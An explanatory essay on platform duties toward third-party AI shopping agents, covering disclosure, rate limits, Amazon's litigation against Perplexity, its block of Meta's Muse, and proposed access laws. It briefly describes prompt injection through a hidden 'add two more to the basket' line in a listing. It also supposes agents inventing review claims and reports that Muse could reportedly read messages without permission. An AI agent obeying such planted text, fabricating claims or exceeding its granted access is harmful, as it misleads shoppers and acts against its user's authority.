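# What online platforms owe when AI agents built by others act on them

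## Agents, accounts and the four duties in question

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps, such as posting or buying, towards a goal someone gave it. Online platforms, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores, are services where third parties post, trade or distribute software. Members of the public now send agents built by one company to platforms run by another. People disagree about what the platform then owes to its other users, to the person who sent the agent and to the public. Some of the answers are legal duties already in force, some are rules that platforms set for themselves, and others are proposals.

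### Who is who

Suppose Maria has a personal agent, an agent that acts for one person, often through that person's own accounts. She tells it to find a coffee grinder under $100 on a large marketplace, buy it, and post a review there two weeks later based on a few remarks she dictates. The agent picks the search terms, compares the listings, fills in the checkout form, and expands her remarks, "a bit loud, grinds fine", into a three-paragraph review.

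*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, uses the term "goal autonomy" for Maria's choice of goal and "solution autonomy" for the agent's choice of how to reach it. Because the agent chooses the means, she cannot fully predict what it will do. It might choose a seller she would have avoided, or write that the grinder has lasted a year.

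The developer is the company or person that builds and supplies the agent. The operator is whoever sets it running on the platform and could stop it, in this case Maria. Her grant of authority to the agent is a delegation, and ideally it has limits (this marketplace, this budget) and she can withdraw it. Reed and colleagues instead call someone in Maria's position the "user", while the EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and a business that puts an agent to work a "deployer".

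Reed and colleagues also use the term "recipient" for anyone who experiences an AI system's action without having helped produce it. In this case the seller, the shoppers who read the review, and the marketplace are all recipients. That makes it awkward to hold the marketplace responsible because, as Reed and colleagues note from earlier legal work, accountability is coherent only where one party both knows about a risk and can control it. Here the developer knows how the agent tends to fail, Maria knows what she asked for, and the marketplace can close the account but may not know that an agent is using it.

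The roles can also overlap. Meta builds a personal agent called Muse and runs it on its own cloud machines, so Meta could stop Maria's agent as surely as she could. Meta also owns Facebook and Instagram, so it is the platform when someone else's agent uses them.

### Three ways in

An agent can have its own account and work through the platform's official programming interface, a set of commands that the platform publishes for other people's software. Typically the developer registers, receives a key and attaches it to every request. The platform therefore knows that the requests come from software and who registered it. It can count the actions taken with each key, limit what the key permits, or cancel it. An account run this way is the clearest case of an automated account, one whose posts or actions come mainly from software. The platform cannot tell from the key alone who asked for a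 particular post or whether any human read it first.

Agents can also take this route when they shop. The entrepreneur Juozas Kaziukėnas inspected Muse's code and found that Muse can buy through interfaces belonging to Shopify, which supplies software for online shops, and Stripe, a payments company, according to PPC Land, a news site about online marketing. These interfaces exchange structured data instead of imitating clicks, but access to them is hard to get. Manil Uppal, who works on commerce tools for agents, says an agent needs approval from Shopify and then from each merchant to buy on Shopify through Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a new shopping standard. Few sites outside Shopify offered such an interface in May 2026. A scan of more than three million websites that month found 26 with the protocol's files.

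Where no such interface exists, the agent opens a browser and uses the site as Maria would, inside her signed-in session. Muse has a mode that types card details into whatever form the shop presents. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can sign in to websites with passwords held in ChatGPT's password manager. The marketplace receives Maria's username, the right password and a series of clicks. It may notice that the session comes from a data centre or that the clicks come at an odd pace, but plenty of people browse through company networks that look much the same. The payment reveals little, since Muse can use a single-use card number. Brent W Peterson, who writes about this kind of commerce, said that to a merchant an agent filling in a form "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years."

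On this route, the marketplace's controls affect Maria as well as her agent. Suspending the account locks out both, and her own clicks count towards any cap on activity. The developer, Meta, has a far better record of what the agent does. Meta says that a separate program called Sentinel must approve everything Muse sends to the internet, and that the user can read a full log of the agent's actions. The marketplace sees none of this unless Meta passes it on. Signed requests, which carry cryptographic proof of where an agent comes from, would give the marketplace some of the information it lacks.

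The remaining route is through an app store. Meta released Muse as an app for iPhones and Android phones, so Maria probably got it from Apple or Google. Both companies can examine an app's software, the permissions it requests and the developer's identity before listing it, and can withdraw it later. They do not see the grinder purchase or the review, which pass between Meta's machines and the marketplace. Withdrawing the app would not stop all use of Muse, which also works through a website and WhatsApp.

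Add-ons put AI companies themselves in something like the storekeeper's position. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch post for Dots, a Dot can reach more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plug-ins. An agent that is an outsider on a marketplace is therefore also a platform for the developers who make its plug-ins.

### Four duties, pulling in two directions

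Most proposals about what platforms owe come down to disclosure, rate limits, monitoring and takedown.

Disclosure happens in two steps. The first is agent identification, in which the platform learns that a visitor is an agent, who supplies it and for whom it acts. The second is telling other people, for instance with a label on the grinder review. A platform that can't identify agents on its own can label only the accounts of self-declared agents.

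A rate limit caps how many requests an account or agent may send, or actions it may take, in a given time. The marketplace might allow sixty page loads a minute and one review per purchase. It can enforce both without judging whether a review is honest, which makes rate limits cheap to run. They are much less effective against someone who spreads the work over a thousand accounts.

Monitoring means that the platform looks for harm without waiting for a complaint, for example by searching for a hundred near-identical grinder reviews posted in one night. On the browser route, monitoring also burdens other customers, because the platform has to watch how all signed-in customers behave to find the agents among them.

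Takedown means removing a post, a listing, an app or a whole account. It often follows a notice-and-action procedure, in which people report illegal content and the platform must decide and respond.

All of these duties can protect people from agents. Other duties, owed to Maria, would require the platform to let her agent in. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent acting for a human should inherit that human's access rights. They propose that websites replace blanket blocks and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep software out) with rate limits and a standard header in which the agent declares its identity, the person it represents and its intent.

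The same measure can therefore appear on both lists and serve nearly opposite purposes. A limit of sixty page loads a minute protects sellers from a flood of traffic, and a marketplace could also offer it to Maria instead of a ban. Disclosure is more awkward because it makes an agent easier both to admit and to shut out, so a developer who expects a ban has good reason not to disclose. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, written by Melcher, Culp and Harned for the law firm Fenwick, still advises developers to identify their agents and honour rate limits, partly because platforms may prefer agents that do. It adds that some platforms may challenge an agent's right to be there even when its user has authorised it.

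The case for inherited access is weakest when it comes to scale. Bandara and colleagues themselves observe that the open web rested on the assumption that each visitor was one person moving at human speed. An agent can reload a listing every minute all night. That is a good reason to pair access with a rate limit, but it does not obviously justify a ban.

Some of the present hostility is also directed at crawlers that gather pages for AI companies, rather than at agents. Bandara and colleagues cite figures from Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, showing that in mid-2025 the AI company Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default that July. These crawlers have little in common with an agent that buys a grinder, so what they do is weak evidence about what such an agent does.

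### Liability shields and terms of service

A liability shield protects a platform from legal responsibility for what third parties post. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of other people's posts. It has exceptions, including copyright and federal crimes, but a platform does not lose protection simply by leaving a post up after a complaint. The EU's Digital Services Act protects a platform that hosts an illegal post only if the platform does not know the post is illegal, or acts promptly once it does. If Maria's agent invents a defamatory story about the seller, an American marketplace can generally leave the review up without being liable, while a European one that ignores a well-founded notice risks liability. Terms of service are the contract that a platform writes and its users accept. They give the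 platform much of its day-to-day power over accounts, since they can forbid automation, limit activity and reserve the right to suspend accounts.

Agents complicate that contract because someone has to accept it. Melcher and colleagues warn that if the agent cannot form a contract on Maria's behalf, the terms may not bind her, and the platform may try to remove the agent or hold its developer directly liable for unauthorised access. They propose that the agent pause, show Maria the terms and log her answer. That seems workable for a marketplace she uses every month, but harder for an agent that compares prices across forty shops in one morning. As a fallback, they suggest that the agent accept the terms first and show them to her afterwards.

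### Autumn 2026

All of this could have stayed a specialist's problem while few people had a personal agent. That changed within about three months.

On 8 September 2026, Meta released Muse, which *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) presented as a personal agent "built for everyone". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase above $200. Volumes exceeded expectations by so much that Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week.

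Other counts suggest how much of this is regular use. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported, from internal data some weeks after the launch, that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cited the research firm Sensor Tower's estimate that seven-day retention in the United States was 30%. Sensor Tower also estimated that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's own advertising spending in the first weeks of October. Heavy promotion probably explains some of the sign-ups, and the 10 million figure overstates how many agents are at work on a given day. Even so, a marketplace has to allow for millions of buyers arriving through the same software.

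OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September, at first for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to the $20 plan and to users in Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Companies on ChatGPT Enterprise get Dots switched on by default. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business seats (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*), which is a rough ceiling on the number of Dots users, not a count of them.

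The agents' tasks matter as much as their numbers. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that monitors apartment listings across several websites, and another that notices a price cut on a television its owner has bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request. Each task is reasonable for one customer to want. But a shop that expected most customers to forget its price-match policy now has customers whose software checks it for them, and a property site now gets continuous visits from agents.

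Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects the browser route to become less common. Meta is working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for secure dealings between a consumer's agent and a business's agent. Li conceded, however, that adoption "will likely be uneven". Until such standards spread, many agents will keep arriving through browsers, the route that gives platforms the least information.

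There are several views on what platforms owe when other people's agents act on them, and some are compatible. One is that a platform may decide which agents to admit, as Amazon argued when it sued Perplexity over its shopping agent. The opposing view is that users have a right to send an agent wherever they could go themselves. Supporters of labelling laws want automated accounts to carry a label that other users can see. Some people would hold operators responsible for what their agents do and ask the platform to act only when it receives notice. Others think large platforms must look for harm from agents even when nobody has complained. Still others want marketplaces and app stores to check sellers and software before admitting them.

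## The view that a platform may decide which agents to admit

On this view, a marketplace is private property that the public visits on the owner's terms. The owner owes its other customers a safe place to shop. It owes Maria, who sent the agent, only what its terms of service promise her, and it owes the agent's developer nothing. Amazon has gone further than any other company in defending this position, in court and on its own site.

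Part of the case is about cost. The platform pays for the servers, and an agent can use them much more heavily than a person does. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue for broad access for agents, but they report hearing from platforms that an agent answering one user's query may generate twenty times the traffic of a human visitor. If Maria would have opened five listings for coffee grinders, her agent might open a hundred, and the marketplace still makes one sale. (They add that most of the automated load today comes from crawlers gathering training data, which their proposal would not protect.)

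The owner also deals with the customer when something goes wrong. If the agent orders the wrong grinder, or a thief takes control of it, Maria will probably ask the marketplace for her money back. Amazon told a federal appeals court that website owners are "entitled, and best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex (2026), a legal news service. But an owner is only well positioned if it can identify the agent, because an unidentified agent can look much like someone with a stolen password. Letting in the wrong one could expose a customer's address, order history and saved cards.

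Amazon insists that agents identify themselves so that platforms can decide whether to admit them. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports that Amazon compares agents to delivery and travel intermediaries. A delivery company tells the restaurant who it is, and the restaurant can decline to work with it.

These arguments support control over unidentified agents better than control over all agents. A platform owner worried about fraud has good reason to turn away software that hides its identity, but less reason to turn away software that identifies itself, keeps to a rate limit and buys what its user asked for. The full version of the owner's view would allow the owner to turn that software away too, without giving a reason.

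### From warnings to an injunction

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company best known for its search engine, began before the lawsuit. Around late 2024, Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using AI agents on Amazon's store. Perplexity agreed, but started again when it released Comet, a web browser with an optional built-in agent called the Assistant, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

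Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products in the Amazon store. The law firm Ropes & Gray says Perplexity declined to give the Assistant its own user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser to a website. A separate string would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and sent a cease-and-desist letter. On 4 November 2025 it sued in San Francisco, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025)).

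The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, a company can win a civil claim under the federal act only if it shows that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information that way. The company must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year. The act also carries criminal penalties.

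Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a service that brought people's social media accounts together, and its users gave it their Facebook passwords. Facebook sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, but it carried on. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could revoke the company's access even though users had shared their passwords willingly. Continuing after the letter was therefore unauthorised access, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. Amazon's complaint also involved users who had agreed to the access and a platform that had objected to it by letter.

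On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, whatever its customers had permitted (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). She banned the Assistant from Amazon and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there. Pattison and colleagues describe the emerging rule as conjunctive, meaning that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. Maria's consent alone would therefore not be enough, and hacking law would enforce the owner's view.

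The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it the following week while considering Perplexity's appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

### Who "accessed" Amazon

On 4 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith wrote their opinion, which concerned the word "accesses" and hardly touched on permission.

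The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person and held that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool. The statutory definition they cited covers companies as well as individuals, so either the shopper or Perplexity could be the one who accessed the computer. The judges chose between them by looking at how Comet works.

Comet runs on the shopper's computer. When she asks for a grinder, the Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. The browser then makes the request to Amazon. According to a friend-of-the-court brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others (2026), Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges found that this matched both companies' accounts. In *Van Buren v. United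 States* (2021), the Supreme Court treated access as entering a computer system or a part of one. Under that definition, the shopper entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help, but Perplexity did not.

*Power Ventures* did not change the result, because the judges read it as a decision about authorisation in which the earlier court had assumed that Power Ventures was the one accessing Facebook. They found a closer comparison in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), where a district court held that a browser extension did not engage in access when it collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension, since it clicks on things, but neither company's servers communicated directly with the platform's, and the judges treated that as decisive.

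This distinction is thin, given how much depends on it. A company whose servers determine every click controls the visit in most practical senses. Amazon argued this when it asked for a rehearing, saying that a user might say only "order paper towels" and Perplexity's software would pick Amazon, present the stored login and click through to checkout. "Perplexity made all the decisions and took all the actions," Amazon said, as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The example is a good reply to the idea that the user chose to visit Amazon, but a weaker argument that any computer other than the user's went there.

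The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an AI-assisted browser. But their own reading makes the shopper the one who accesses Amazon. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users (comments on McCarthy, 2026, in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). *Van Buren* gives users some protection, since a person entitled to see information, as Maria is with her own Amazon account, does not break the federal act by viewing it for an improper purpose.

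The California claim failed for the same reason. That statute may define access more broadly, but it still applies to the person who causes the access. The judges found that the remaining considerations also favoured Perplexity. According to MediaPost, they thought a ban would leave shoppers with fewer options and hold back a new technology for no good reason.

### What the ruling left open

The judges stressed that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, or whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be accessing the site.

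ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the appeals court did not rule on authorisation. The court therefore left open whether Judge Chesney was right that an agent needs two permissions, though that reasoning no longer has effect. If Amazon can show in a later case that a developer did access its computers, the question of permission will arise again. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary order, the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

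A short footnote matters to platform owners because it says the outcome does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through the terms of service it sets for its users.

Amazon asked on 18 August for a new hearing before eleven of the court's judges. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 21 September Amazon was accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could be serious for Perplexity, because the August ruling depends on the premise that its servers do not contact Amazon's directly.

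### What an owner can still do

The August ruling removed one remedy against an agent that gains access to a platform, but it gave no agent a right to enter, as Amazon showed within seven weeks.

Amazon asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, and Meta declined, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). On Sunday 20 September, Muse users who tried to shop on Amazon began to see a pop-up. The message, quoted in The News International's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (2026), said that "continued access by an unauthorised AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use" and reminded customers that they had agreed to those conditions. Amazon complained that Meta had not told it Muse was coming, that Muse did not identify itself when browsing, and that it seemed to capture customers' credentials.

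Meta says that Muse's AI model never has access to a password, because a separate secure system stores it. Both companies could be right, since Meta can hold a password without exposing it to the model, and Amazon has reason to care that Meta holds it either way. The News International also mentions reports that Muse could read users' messages without the necessary permission switched on. Those reports don't directly involve Amazon, but they make it easier to understand why a platform owner would be reluctant to rely on a developer's assurances.

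The pop-up addresses Maria because she is the one who accepted Amazon's terms. To enforce them, Amazon can warn her, suspend her account or, in theory, sue her, but none of these options is attractive when she is trying to spend money. A contract claim against the developer is harder unless the developer also agreed to the terms, though such claims can succeed. On appeal, the data company hiQ defeated LinkedIn's hacking claim over the scraping of public profiles, but the district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended in 2022 with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

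Amazon had expressed its wishes clearly, and the law often backs a clear refusal. But Goldman sees a policy problem in relying on contract. If every site writes its own rules about agents, people will break some of them without knowing, and site owners tend to claim more control than they need.

Technical blocking avoids these difficulties because the owner doesn't have to prove anything to a court, but the owner does have to recognise the agent. Many sites publish a file called robots.txt that lists, by name, the automated visitors they want to stay away. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon added rules in November 2025 against ChatGPT-User, which fetches live pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, and against OpenAI's search crawler. Amazon could list these visitors because OpenAI gives them names. Manic (2026) observed in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing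 To Say* that Muse had no name to list. Amazon therefore turned to its Conditions of Use and the pop-up.

Some defences against AI agents also burden customers who have never used one. Since July, Amazon's order confirmation emails have left out product names and pictures, which The News International attributes to a fear that competing AI systems would harvest them. This makes the emails less useful, and a platform owner that says it acts for its customers has to weigh that harm too.

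Manic also wrote that the federal hacking act "was gone" as an option against Muse. That probably overstates the August ruling. Comet makes its requests from the shopper's computer, whereas Muse runs on Meta's cloud machines, and Meta stores the login details that users supply. Ropes & Gray warns that the result may differ when an agent communicates with a website's servers without going through the user's device. The facts of Muse look much more like those of *Power Ventures* than those of Comet, because a company's own computers visit the site with a willing user's credentials after the site's owner has said no.

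Platforms can also sue in tort, mainly for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court barred an auction-comparison company from crawling eBay's site with software that made up about 1.5% of its daily traffic. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, California's highest court rejected Intel's claim against a man who had sent mass emails to tens of thousands of its employees, because he had neither damaged nor impaired its servers. Pattison and colleagues conclude that such claims are rare and hard to win. An agent buying one grinder plainly doesn't impair a platform's servers. Millions of agents reloading listings all night might, but the platform would then have to show how much of the strain came from the agents of the developer it was suing.

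Trademark law is narrower. It could help Amazon against a developer that used its name or logo in a way that made shoppers think Amazon had endorsed the agent, but it gives Amazon no control over an agent that only shops on its site.

### The ticket brokers' software

An older case, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), suggests that owners may do better with these other claims than the August ruling implies. RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to get scarce seats. Goldman, who still teaches the case, says its facts remain murky. As he understands it, the brokers ran the software themselves and RMG helped, for instance by relaying their purchase requests through many internet addresses associated with RMG to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block.

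Ticketmaster won a preliminary injunction against RMG, on grounds that included copyright and breach of its terms of use. Goldman asks how the Comet reasoning would affect that result. If the person running the tool is the one who acts, perhaps Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers. Or perhaps *RMG* means that Amazon should beat Perplexity on some theory other than hacking. He suggests that courts could reconcile the cases by examining how much the software company does to help, but that this would lead to inconsistent rulings and expensive litigation, since nobody yet knows how much help makes a company liable.

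One reason to treat RMG more harshly is that its relaying put its own resources between the broker and the site and served to defeat a block. Another is that seats were scarce. Each seat that a broker's software took was one that a fan buying manually did not get, so Ticketmaster could say that it was protecting its other customers. Amazon can't say that about a coffee grinder with thousands in stock, but it could about a limited-edition console, where a platform owner's case for excluding agents is much stronger.

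### Whether a court could force a platform to open

Once a platform successfully blocks an agent, the developer, not the platform, needs a legal argument. Antitrust law seems the natural source, especially against Amazon, whose own shopping assistant, Rufus, competes with the agents the company excludes. The main obstacle is the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko*.

Verizon owned the local telephone network in New York, and a customer of a rival company complained that Verizon was giving rivals poor access to it. The Court held that the alleged conduct did not violate antitrust law, because even a dominant company generally has no duty to help its competitors. It reasoned that companies invest less in building something valuable if they must then share it, and that judges are poorly suited to setting the terms of sharing.

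The second reason applies well to agents. A court that ordered Amazon to admit Muse would need to decide how many pages an agent may load, what it must disclose, and who pays when it buys the wrong thing. The court would then have to revise those decisions as agents changed.

The Court made an exception in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), where it upheld liability against a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains and stopped offering a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth. Pattison and colleagues treat the case as the outer limit of the duty to deal, and they expect platforms to argue that blocking agents falls outside it. Amazon would have a strong argument against Perplexity, because the Aspen companies had cooperated for years, whereas Amazon has been asking Perplexity to keep its agents out since about 2024.

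A developer might do better by challenging a platform's redesign than by demanding access. In *C.R. Bard v. M3 Systems* (1998), Bard had changed its biopsy gun in a way that shut out other companies' needles, and the court found the change anticompetitive. Pattison and colleagues suggest that a platform could face similar liability if it rebuilt its interface to exclude rival agents and gave its users little or nothing in return. Amazon would answer that keeping unidentified software out of customers' accounts benefits those customers. A court would need evidence from inside the platform to decide whether that is true in a given case.

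*Trinko* also leaves legislators free to act. Congress had already required Verizon to share its network, and the Court only declined to add a second duty under antitrust law. A statute could create a duty to admit agents. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft on the subject, the AI AGENT Act, in June 2026.

### Restrictions tied to a stated harm

Pattison and colleagues propose a compromise in which platforms could still restrict agents but would have to disclose what they allow, what they block and why. Each restriction would also have to be proportionate to a concrete risk.

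They define a concrete risk as a probability of harm supported by evidence about the kind of agent in question. The evidence can come from incidents and audits, or from safety tests that show a credible way for the harm to happen, so a platform would not have to wait until an account is stolen. They then apply a test familiar from constitutional law. The restriction must advance its stated aim, there must be no less restrictive way to achieve that aim, and the restriction must not do more harm than good.

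They accept server load, fraud, safety and other people's privacy as legitimate grounds for excluding agents, along with stopping conduct that would be illegal if the user did it herself. A support group or another forum meant for humans could also exclude them if it gave a specific reason. Keeping customers' data locked in or protecting a competitive position would not count.

Pattison and colleagues are more tentative about advertising, which may be the most expensive question for Amazon. TechSpot puts Amazon's advertising revenue last year at $68 billion, around a tenth of the company's total, and agents do not look at sponsored listings the way people do. Pattison and colleagues think that protecting this income may turn out to be an illegitimate ground for excluding agents, because the law lets people use ad blockers. The comparison only partly supports their view, because websites may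 also refuse to serve visitors who use ad blockers, and many do.

Amazon's block of Muse is a useful test case. Amazon told users that it was blocking the agent, which satisfies much of the disclosure requirement. (Pattison and colleagues argue that a platform which promises access and then quietly degrades agents may already be deceiving consumers under federal law.) Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons. Blocking an agent that will not identify itself does serve those aims. Muse would also fail the proposal's requirements that agents identify themselves and show that a user has authorised them.

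A complete ban fails the test if a less restrictive measure would deal with the security risk. Amazon could, for example, announce that it will admit any agent that identifies itself, keeps to a rate limit and asks the customer to confirm each purchase. But Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse altogether, and had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not welcome. Neither developer could expect identification to get its agent admitted, yet Amazon could then cite the missing identification as a reason for the block.

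An owner would object that someone else judges whether the milder measure is good enough, while the owner bears the loss if that judgement is wrong. The objection is fair for a small forum with no security staff, which could not produce the evidence the test requires. It is weaker for Amazon, which can measure the fraud, returns and server load that agents cause and could publish the figures with its ban.

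## The view that users have a right to send an agent

On this view, if Maria may search a marketplace, read her order history and buy a coffee grinder there, she may have software do those things for her. The agent relies on her rights rather than any of its own, so a marketplace that serves her must also serve the agent, as long as the agent does nothing she could not do herself. The marketplace's owner can still set limits for particular reasons, such as server load, but cannot simply refuse the agent.

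Civil liberties groups made part of this argument in two briefs on 8 April 2026, while Perplexity was appealing the order that banned its shopping assistant from Amazon. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, went further that summer with a bill that would require large platforms to admit agents.

### In the user's shoes

The American Civil Liberties Union wrote its brief with the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that a service "stands in the user's shoes" when it fetches information she is entitled to see, at her request and with her consent. For the purposes of hacking law, the user is the one acting and the service is only helping her. On this view, Maria is entitled to decide to share her order history with Perplexity, even if Amazon dislikes her decision.

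The brief cites *Facebook v. Power Ventures* for this, which is awkward because Facebook won that case by relying on a cease-and-desist letter. The ACLU replies that a letter should not have so much power, since a private company could then make an ordinary activity a federal crime by objecting to it. The Ninth Circuit's August ruling did not decide that question.

The ACLU and the Knight Institute are mainly worried about journalists and researchers, who use similar tools to study platforms. New York University's Ad Observatory gave volunteers a browser extension that recorded the political adverts Facebook showed them. Meta threatened legal action, citing a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The FTC replied that the settlement allowed good-faith research. The brief also cites a survey of 167 academics and researchers that found more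 than 100 studies of X had stalled, changed course or ended. Over half of those interviewed mentioned fearing that X would sue.

These cases are a good reason to doubt a platform that says it is excluding software for its users' sake. But most of them involve tools that collect information, whereas Maria's agent also buys and posts, so they support a right to gather information through an agent more strongly than a right to act through one.

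The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla add that most Amazon pages are public, and that a public page does not become private because the visitor is signed in. They also say shoppers lose out when sites can block comparison tools, and cite one estimate that weakened airfare comparison services cost $7.3 billion a year.

Even if the briefs are right on every point, they don't establish that Maria has a right to send her agent. They oppose punishing Perplexity, but they don't request an order making Amazon serve anyone. Similarly, Maria can send her nephew to a shop with a list, but the shop can generally turn him away.

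### Screen readers, password managers and ad blockers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief compares Comet to password managers and to the screen readers that read pages aloud to blind people. If a website could forbid any tool that changes how people use it, the brief argues, it could forbid these too. The worry has some basis. In 2020 Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, citing hacking laws, to the makers of the Friendly Social Browser, which changed how Facebook looked and worked for people who chose to install it.

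The comparison with screen readers is a weak description of what agents do. A screen reader describes a page the user has opened, and she decides what to press. It adds almost no traffic to the site. If a seller hides the sentence "add two more to the basket" in a listing, a screen reader reads it out, while an agent may obey it. This is prompt injection, in which outside text gets an AI model to act as though its user had given the instruction.

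Screen readers also have legal support that agents lack, because disability law often requires businesses to make their services accessible. That support could extend to some agents. A blind shopper who cannot use a badly built checkout might be able to complete her purchase with an agent, and a ban on all agents would prevent that. Her claim is stronger than Maria's, because Maria could buy the grinder herself in five minutes.

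Password managers are closer to agents in that they hold a person's login details and enter them for her. But a password manager stops once she is signed in, and most are built so that the company behind them cannot read what they store. Comet is partly similar to a password manager because, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a user's password stays on her own device. Muse is less similar, because Meta keeps the login details on its own systems and its agent continues to the checkout.

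Ad blockers, which the brief does not mention, may be the best match. An ad blocker serves the user against the site's wishes and costs the site money. If agents had the same legal status, Maria could use hers, but Amazon could still block it. She would need a statute to prevent that.

### Warner's bill

Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 to collect comments, as DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) explains. He introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. Its official record, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026), lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the commerce committee. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the introduced bill has the same main parts as the draft.

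The AI AGENT Act's prospects look poor. It will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Warner's earlier ACCESS Act would have made large social networks let users move their data to rival services. The 2023 version, the U.S. Senate's *To promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs* (2023), had four co-sponsors from both parties, but Congress did not pass it. The AI AGENT Act still matters as the most detailed attempt so far to turn the user's-shoes argument into duties.

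The Office of Senator Mark Warner's draft *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026) covers any consumer platform with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in at least one month of the past year. The ACCESS Act's threshold was 100 million monthly users, according to BillTrack50's *ACCESS Act of 2025* (2025). The draft counts social media, shopping, personal finance and AI services as platforms, so a popular chatbot might have to admit rivals' agents too.

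Every user of such a platform would have a right of delegation, which would let her appoint one or more agents to manage her interactions, purchases, posts and account settings "on the same terms as a user". The platform would have to maintain an interface for those agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It could not redesign that interface, or rewrite its terms of use, in a way that unreasonably kept agents out. A platform that connects its own agent would have to offer competing agents an equivalent connection.

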